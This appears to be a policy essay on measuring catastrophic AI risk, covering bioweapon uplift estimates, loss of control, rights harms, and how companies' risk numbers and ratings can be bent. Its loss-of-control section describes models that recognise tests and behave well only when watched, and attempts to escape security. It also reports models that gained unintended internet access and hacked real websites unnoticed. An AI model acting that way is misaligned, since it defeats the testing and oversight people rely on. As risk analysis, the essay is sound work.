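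Righetti considers a future AI that enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to build a virus as complex as influenza, and helps with planning. The number of people able to build such a virus would rise elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people would rise only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, partly because Righetti thinks trained biologists are more likely to try than the graduates who would join them. Expected deaths would increase by 12,000 a year. Righetti assumes no new safeguards.

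The 1.0% estimate has a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. That range extends from likelihood score 2 to score 4 on the British risk register, which covers two years for malicious threats. Eleven reviewers gave similar middle estimates, with a median of 0.6% for the future AI. They read Righetti's analysis before answering, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

The share of people who would try is the hardest part to estimate. For biologists with doctorates, Righetti's range is 0.03 to 3 per million each year, a hundredfold spread. Public records may miss most attempts. They show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number was more than ten a year.

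This uncertainty is so large that better laboratory trials would do little to reduce the total uncertainty. An assessor could multiply the trial's 1.4 by Righetti's estimate for biologists, assuming that the two errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. Uncertainty about how many people would try makes the result uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and including the trial's uncertainty raises that factor only to 10.6. Intelligence agencies may have evidence that could narrow the estimate of how many people would try, but outside researchers mostly do not.

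Forecasters also treat laboratory skill as only part of the danger. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the trial's results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

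The forecasters then considered a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Their median estimate of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They may have attributed about a third of the original risk to novices, since multiplying that third by five and leaving the rest unchanged gives 2.3 times the total. The rest would include accidents and attacks by experts, which the question also covered and which help for novices would not affect. Or they may have expected most of the newly capable novices to fail outside the laboratory. In either case, an assessor should not assume that risk rises in proportion to novices' success in a trial.

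Chemical weapons need their own trials, because skill in biology does not carry over to chemistry. Some other evidence about biological weapons may still apply, since Caputo and colleagues note that a group willing to use one kind of weapon might also use the other. The size of the harm should be easier to model for chemical weapons, because chemicals do not reproduce and spread from person to person as a virus does.

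### Loss of control

No AI system has escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how often this would happen. Caputo and colleagues add that the severity of an escape is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. An escaped model might only waste some computing power before someone shuts it down, or it might kill everyone.

Developers see smaller failures, such as models breaking rules during tests, but nobody knows how the rate of these failures relates to the chance of a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues also say that near misses are poorly documented. Analysts of cyberattacks have a standard list of the steps attackers take, but no such list exists for loss of control.

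Tests may also fail to show how a model would behave in real use. Suppose researchers run 1,000 tests and the model never tries to escape. By the earlier formula, they could be 95% confident that it tries less than 0.3% of the time. Now suppose the model recognizes 900 of the tests and behaves well in them only because it is being watched. Only the other 100 tests are informative, so the upper limit rises to 3%. If the model recognizes every test, the results set no upper limit. Researchers may not be able to tell which case they are in, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

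SaferAI has chosen a more qualitative approach here, but other people have tried numbers. A participant in an AI safety course, for instance, built a Monte Carlo model that gives one score, D, to a model's dangerous abilities and another, R, to the safeguards around it. A standard S-shaped curve turns the difference into a probability:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(D − R − T))),

where T sets the point at which the risk starts to climb quickly and k sets how steep the climb is. For the AI models of the time, the median result was one in 60.5 million. When the author raised the scores for dangerous abilities to represent future AI, the median became 14.5%, with results from 1.2% to 81%.

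The author chose the safeguard scores, the weights, T and k by judgment. Halving k would change the first result from one in 60.5 million to about one in 7,800, and no observation so far could show which value is right. The exercise can help two people see whether they disagree about AI's abilities or about the safeguards, but almost no evidence supports the probabilities.

Parts of the problem are easier to measure. Engineers could instruct a model to try to escape 100 times and count how often their security stops it. If the security stops 95 attempts, they have some evidence of how well it works against that model, provided the model tried as hard as it could. They would still not know how likely the model is to try to escape without instructions.

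### Rights and public debate

People have documented many cases of discrimination by automated systems, but the harm is hard to quantify because it has no clear unit. Caputo and colleagues say that damage to fundamental rights or to the information people rely on seems "inherently qualitative". Ziosi and colleagues think even ranked categories may not capture harms such as discrimination well.

Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 12% of qualified applicants from one ethnic group and 8% from another. A company can track whether this gap of four percentage points shrinks, but the gap does not measure how bad the discrimination is compared with a data breach or a death. Counting lost wages would capture part of the harm, but it would treat discrimination against low-paid workers as less serious than the same discrimination against executives.

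Harm to public debate is even harder to quantify. Researchers can count false articles or measure how many people change their minds after talking to a chatbot. But a change of mind is a harm only if the chatbot misled the person, and people who disagree about politics will often disagree about whether it did.

Defenders of measurement can reply that partial indicators are better than none. Ziosi and colleagues list incident databases and field studies of how AI affects its users as sources of evidence on real-world harm. These can show that a problem is growing, or that one system discriminates more than another, without putting a price on a right. Reports to the main databases are voluntary, though, so a rising incident count may partly reflect more attention from journalists.

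Indicators cannot support every decision that a common unit would. Some industries accept a new risk if they reduce another by at least as much. Applied to AI, that principle could let a company offset discrimination by preventing fraud, and many people would reject that trade whatever the figures. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole AI system unacceptable, but it should if rights cannot be traded off.

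### Numbers, then scenarios, then capabilities

Caputo and colleagues propose three ways to assess these risks, in order of preference. Assessors should estimate likelihood and harm numerically where they can. Where they can't, they should use scenarios, placing a system in the highest tier if it could bring about the whole harmful scenario and in a lower tier if it could bring about only part of it. They should use capability thresholds for risks that suit neither method.

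This order puts the methods that deal most directly with harm first, but it is less clear when an assessor should move from one method to the next. The memo rejects numbers with "unacceptably large error bars" and calls for criteria to decide how large that is, but doesn't provide them. As with risk bands, the acceptable error should depend on the decision. Righetti's range of 0.15% to 13% is precise enough for a regulator that would act on any yearly chance above 0.1%, but not for one whose limit is 1%.

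A more serious worry is that quantified risks will crowd out worse ones that haven't been quantified. Jackson and colleagues complain that analysts often quantify what they have data on instead of what matters most to the harm. Suppose a regulator has $100 million to spend and can show that a safeguard against fraud would prevent $300 million in losses. A safeguard against loss of control costs the same but is supported only by a scenario. If the regulator ranks projects by proven savings, it will in effect value the second safeguard at zero.

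The regulator could instead work out how likely the disaster would have to be for the second safeguard to save more. If loss of control would cost $10 trillion and the safeguard would cut its yearly chance, p, by a tenth, the condition is

0.1 × p × $10 trillion > $300 million, or p > 0.03%.

Someone who cannot confidently put the chance below 0.03% then has a reason to take the second safeguard seriously. This keeps the unmeasured risk in the comparison, but anyone can make a safeguard look worthwhile by imagining a larger disaster, a weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor object to in arguments about extinction. The reduction of a tenth is also a guess. A regulator might prefer to reserve part of its budget for risks it cannot quantify. The size of that share would be a political choice, but officials could defend it publicly.

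Nobody has measured how often crowding out happens. Coxon's warning of extinction reached a huge audience despite a lack of data. Crowding out seems more likely inside agencies that must justify their spending with figures.

Even within a single risk, regulators who relied on the available trials would know most about the attackers who are least likely to succeed, because researchers can recruit novices for a laboratory trial far more easily than experts or members of a weapons program. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that only Anthropic runs uplift trials with experts, and that people outside the company cannot repeat them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that even a modest improvement could matter more for a government with specialists and advanced laboratories, although its proportional improvement may be smaller. Insiders are a separate danger because they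 can bypass checks that would stop an outsider.

Assessors could reduce this problem by applying the memo's order to each step of a risk instead of to the whole risk. For a biological attack, they could use trials to estimate laboratory success, scenarios to examine what a skilled insider might do, and capability tests for abilities too new for either. Only part of the risk would then have a number, and readers could see which part.

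## Whether numbers or words are easier to bend

AI companies assess the risks of products they hope to sell, so a low estimate can be worth a lot of money to them. Campaigners for a ban have an interest in a high one. An assessor with an interest in the result can bend either a number or a word, but the methods and the chance of being noticed differ between the two.

### What "very low" rules out

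Companies mostly use words to describe the danger they will not accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, report that OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI doesn't say what probability of such harm would be too high. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for stronger safeguards if a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders can't tell how much acceleration or help would meet these thresholds.

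Anthropic is more exact about its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its usual rate. In the policy's example, computing power and better algorithms normally multiply to a ninefold gain in a year, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain, as much as two normal years. A reader who took doubling to mean an 18-fold gain would expect the company to declare the threshold crossed much sooner. But the doubling counts only if automation is plausibly a substantial cause of it, which the company still has to judge.

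Anthropic also publishes verdicts on the overall risk from its models. The table takes them from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February (2026), and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The table's last verdict comes from Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

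| Date | Risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misaligned AI acting on its own | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by AI | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research | Very low |
| February 2026 | Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | New types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
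| April 2026 | Misaligned AI (Claude Mythos Preview) | Very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Low |

The February summary gives no range for "low" or "very low". Suppose "very low" means less than 1% a year and the true chance is 10%. On average, nine years in ten would still pass without a catastrophe, and those years could hardly show that the verdict was wrong.

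The premises behind a verdict are easier to test. Anthropic relies partly on its ability to notice when a model misbehaves. But in one evaluation, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and nobody noticed until a later review, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The company also discovered an eleven-month gap in the filters that block dangerous requests. It then raised its past risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon, though no higher than "low", according to a security blogger in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

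So the words did respond to evidence, but a label can also stay the same when the risk changes. In April Anthropic judged that the risk had risen and kept the label "very low". A company that had published 0.2% would have had to publish a higher figure or explain why not. The February report also gives one risk two labels. Its summary rates the risk from automated research "very low", while a later passage calls it "low for the time being". The security blogger wrote in August that this rating "stays at 'low'", which matches the later passage but not the summary.

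Anthropic (2026) describes these documents as "Risk Reports that quantify risk", and they contain some numbers. The February report, for instance, addresses sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. The summary doesn't give a starting figure, so an increase of half could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 0.01% to 0.015%.

### What the companies leave out

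Stelling and colleagues, who mostly work at SaferAI, scored 12 companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. No company scored higher than Meta's 22% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and OpenAI and xAI came next with 16% and 13%. A complete definition would resemble the example in the paper's glossary, which is less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year.

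The low scores partly reflect what SaferAI counts. Meta got 75% for describing in words the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread losses from automated fraud. It lost most of its points because it attached no probability to those outcomes and described no process for choosing its limits. Someone who thinks such probabilities are guesses would mark Meta less harshly. But the lack of a process is still a fair complaint, since a company can also consult outsiders about a limit stated in words. The scores also cover documents rather than behavior, and some of the documents are out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored.

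Collman, Rogero and Brewer go further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, accusing the companies of writing as if a danger that nobody has found were absent. To show this, they insert words they consider missing into the companies' sentences. For example, they add "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that its basic safeguards are appropriate for its current models. They published the essay through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, but they speak only for themselves.

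Collman and colleagues' best example is an AI that is extraordinarily good at persuading people. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that it did not understand this danger well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman and colleagues reply that ignorance is no reason to leave a danger out, though a company could reasonably do so after showing that the chance of catastrophe was below some stated figure. They want companies to publish estimates for every source of risk, including dangers nobody has thought of, and to show that the total justifies continuing.

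Collman and colleagues are right that omitting a risk has the same effect as estimating it at zero. But a figure for dangers no one has imagined would have very little evidence behind it, and a company could choose a convenient one. Collman and colleagues also have expectations about what the numbers would show. They think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence at the current level of understanding, and they predict that honest numbers would expose the companies as reckless. Anthropic has since met part of their demand by publishing an overall judgment. It concluded in February that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", but the summary gives no figures for the costs or the benefits.

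### How to get the number you want

Collman and colleagues name NASA as an organization that often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure, but NASA also produced a notoriously bad one. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the official investigation, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. One official argument was that a spacecraft carrying people must have a chance of success very close to 100%, which assumes the desired answer. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew.

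The numbers misled NASA's managers, but they also showed Feynman that the managers' and engineers' estimates of the shuttle's risk differed by a factor of a thousand. Words could have hidden that disagreement, because both groups could have signed a statement that the shuttle was "safe enough to fly".

Choosing the experts and the event may be enough to get a convenient figure without inventing one. From the surveys described earlier, a company could truthfully report that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, and a campaigner that they put it at 21.5%.

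A company could also bend a numerical limit by dividing a risk into smaller categories. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how American regulators once applied a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from rocket launches (debris, toxic gas and blast). The regulators later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the sum of the original three. If a company could divide its risk into ten categories, each with a limit of 30 in a million, it could comply with every limit while imposing a total risk of 300 in a million.

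A risk estimate that covers only a short period can leave out dangers that take longer to develop. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would suit companies' yearly planning, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a 12-month estimate could miss that risk.

The reported risk also depends on the baseline. Suppose three companies release equally dangerous models, and each counts only the danger its own model adds to what the other two already make possible. All three can report an added risk of zero. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in several companies' policies that allow comparisons with competitors, and warn that these could lower standards across the industry. Anthropic now promises to report the absolute risk too.

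Estimates with several steps are especially easy to adjust. If an analyst lowers each of five factors by 37%, the result falls tenfold, because

0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.10.

Experts on cyberattacks disagreed by more than that about single factors, so a reviewer might not object to any of the five changes. Koessler and colleagues propose giving each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person would estimate how AI affects the attackers' planning, another how it affects their access to materials, and so on. This makes it hard for anyone to work backward from the total, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the assessors share. If they are all loyal to the company that employs them, for example, each could still slightly lower their own figure.

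### Sixteen employees and a box marked "<50%"

Anthropic's February assessment of automated research shows how a survey's design can favor an answer. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, was too good for most of the relevant tests to be informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

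METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the questions and criticized them in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees could have ticked that box while believing the chance was 40%, which would not support a verdict of "very low". Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening lines that the company would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level.

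Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them for clarification, then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it received only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on answers that point one way can bias a result even if everyone is honest. If three employees misread the question in a way that made the model look dangerous and three misread it in a way that made the model look safe, contacting only the first three leaves the other three errors uncorrected.

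METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. So Anthropic's verdict was probably right, but its published evidence was too weak to show it. Anthropic had acknowledged in February that ruling out this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

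### Would ten times more change anything?

Quantification theater means producing numbers to reassure or persuade people when no decision depends on the numbers. One way to detect it is to ask whether anyone would act differently if the figure were ten times higher (or ten times lower, if it is already above 10%).

An aircraft maker's estimate passes this test. If the maker puts the chance of a catastrophic failure at 0.5 in a billion per flight hour, a figure ten times higher would exceed the limit of one in a billion, and the maker would have to change the design. The press release for the 1975 reactor study fails the test, because it would have carried the same reassuring message if nuclear plants had been 1,000 times less likely than other activities to cause fatal accidents, instead of 10,000 times.

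The test can be unfair to a very safe system. If the limit is one in a million and the estimate is one in a billion, a tenfold error wouldn't change the decision, but a ten-thousandfold error would. The assessor should therefore be able to name some figure that would change the decision, since otherwise the estimate has no effect on it.

Ratings in words can also be just for show. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, and Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic did decide against releasing a more capable internal model, but thezvi sees several possible reasons for that, including that it may have built the model mainly for internal work. An outsider can't tell whether the new rating affected any decision, or whether a rating of "moderate" would have.

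### What the rules accept

Neither the European Union nor California requires companies to put a number on the probability of catastrophe. Under the EU's AI Act, measures against the risks of the most advanced models must take account of their "severity and probability". Companies can show they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which asks them to model and estimate these risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define the state of the art and that experts have not agreed on one. Companies may give the estimate in words, ranges or both.

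The Code requires companies to judge whether a risk is acceptable using measurable tiers based on what a model can do. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. Measurable tiers are easier to check than a verdict such as "moderate", but a company can meet the requirement without anyone knowing how much harm it expects at each tier.

California's SB 53 also leaves the method largely open. It defines a catastrophe in numbers, as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, but describes the probability only in words, requiring the risk to be "foreseeable and material". Large developers must publish a safety policy and face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as one.

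Fines for broken promises give companies a reason to promise little. A company can avoid breaking its word by saying that it "may consider" pausing development under certain conditions, rather than that it will. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could probably challenge a published figure of 0.01% more easily than the phrase "very low", so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to use the phrase. Regulators who want numbers may have to require them, or protect companies that publish honest estimates that turn out to be wrong.

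### Letting estimates inform thresholds

Koessler and colleagues suggest a way to use risk estimates without relying on them too heavily. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then estimate how much risk models of different abilities would create, and use the results to help set capability thresholds. The company would then mostly test each new model against those thresholds instead of estimating its risk afresh.

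Suppose a company decides that its models may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major epidemic (the figures are invented). It estimates that a model that doubled novices' success in a laboratory would add 0.03 points, and one that quintupled it would add 0.2 points. The company might then require stronger safeguards for any model that triples novices' success, which it can measure in a trial, unlike a 0.1-point change in the chance of an epidemic.

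This arrangement makes some kinds of bending harder. The company chooses the acceptable risk before it knows how dangerous its next product is, so it can't decide afterward that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. The same units also apply to different dangers, so readers can see whether the company is stricter about biology than about cyberattacks. Koessler and colleagues note that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause great harm, not how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict, because society's defenses or other factors may prevent the harm.

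They would not set thresholds from the estimates alone, because the estimates are still unreliable. Expert judgment and principles of safe design, such as having backup protections, should count too. A company could even keep a threshold that its own estimates suggest is too loose, if the ability in question has large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This is sensible advice for an honest company, but others could use it to excuse a threshold they know is too loose. That would be harder if companies had to publish their estimates, their thresholds and their reasons for any mismatch between the two.

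Someone also has to choose the acceptable risk, and no standard figure exists. Koessler and colleagues cite limits from different industries and countries for accidents that kill 1,000 people, and these range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year. A company free to choose its precedent could pick a limit 100,000 times looser than another company's. Koessler and colleagues therefore regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set the limit.

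### Making bending harder

Publishing the reasoning behind an estimate is the easiest remedy, and it has already produced useful information. thezvi was initially skeptical of Anthropic's reports but changed his mind because the company disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld. However, companies choose what to include in their reports. METR learned about the "<50%" box because Anthropic privately sent it the survey questions, and a reader with only the February report would not have known to object.

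Outside reviewers can ask for such details, if the company lets them. METR's criticisms led Anthropic to plan corrections to its report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and METR wants to end such vetoes. The review was also slow. METR finished it in late April, nearly three weeks after Anthropic had published its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a model the review did not cover. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at other times, but thezvi reports that it did not do so for the August report.

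Companies could also commit to their estimates and thresholds before testing a model. Otherwise they can move the threshold once they know the result. xAI's draft safety policy contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final policy, published in August, left those thresholds out. Google DeepMind's earlier policy gave a doubling of the rate of AI progress as an example of "substantially accelerating", and the next version dropped the figure. Neither company clearly explained its changes, so Stelling and colleagues can't say whether there were good reasons for them. Anthropic did publish a long explanation when it withdrew its promise to pause development unilaterally.

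Thresholds sometimes need to change as the people who set them learn more about the danger. thezvi accepts this but wants companies to honor a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, and expects that they won't. A reasonable compromise would be to apply any looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the change. The company could still correct a threshold it had set too strictly, but the change wouldn't apply to a model it was about to release.

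A record of past estimates lets outsiders check whether an assessor tends to be too optimistic. Anthropic's policy already requires each report to discuss changes in safeguards since the last one, and the revised rating for chemical and biological weapons shows that the company will sometimes correct itself. But nobody can score a rating of "very low" against what happened. Companies could fix this by publishing a numerical range for each label, as risk registers do, along with numerical forecasts of smaller events that would undermine the verdict. For example, they could estimate the chance that a safety filter fails for more than a week before anyone notices.

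Suppose a report contains 20 forecasts of this kind, each giving a 5% chance that some safeguard fails within six months. If the forecasts are right and the failures are independent, the company should expect one failure, and the chance of four or more is less than 2%. Four failures would therefore be good evidence that the company was overconfident about its safeguards, and this evidence could come long before any catastrophe. The company could still protect its record by forecasting only events it knew were unlikely, so an outside reviewer should choose the questions.
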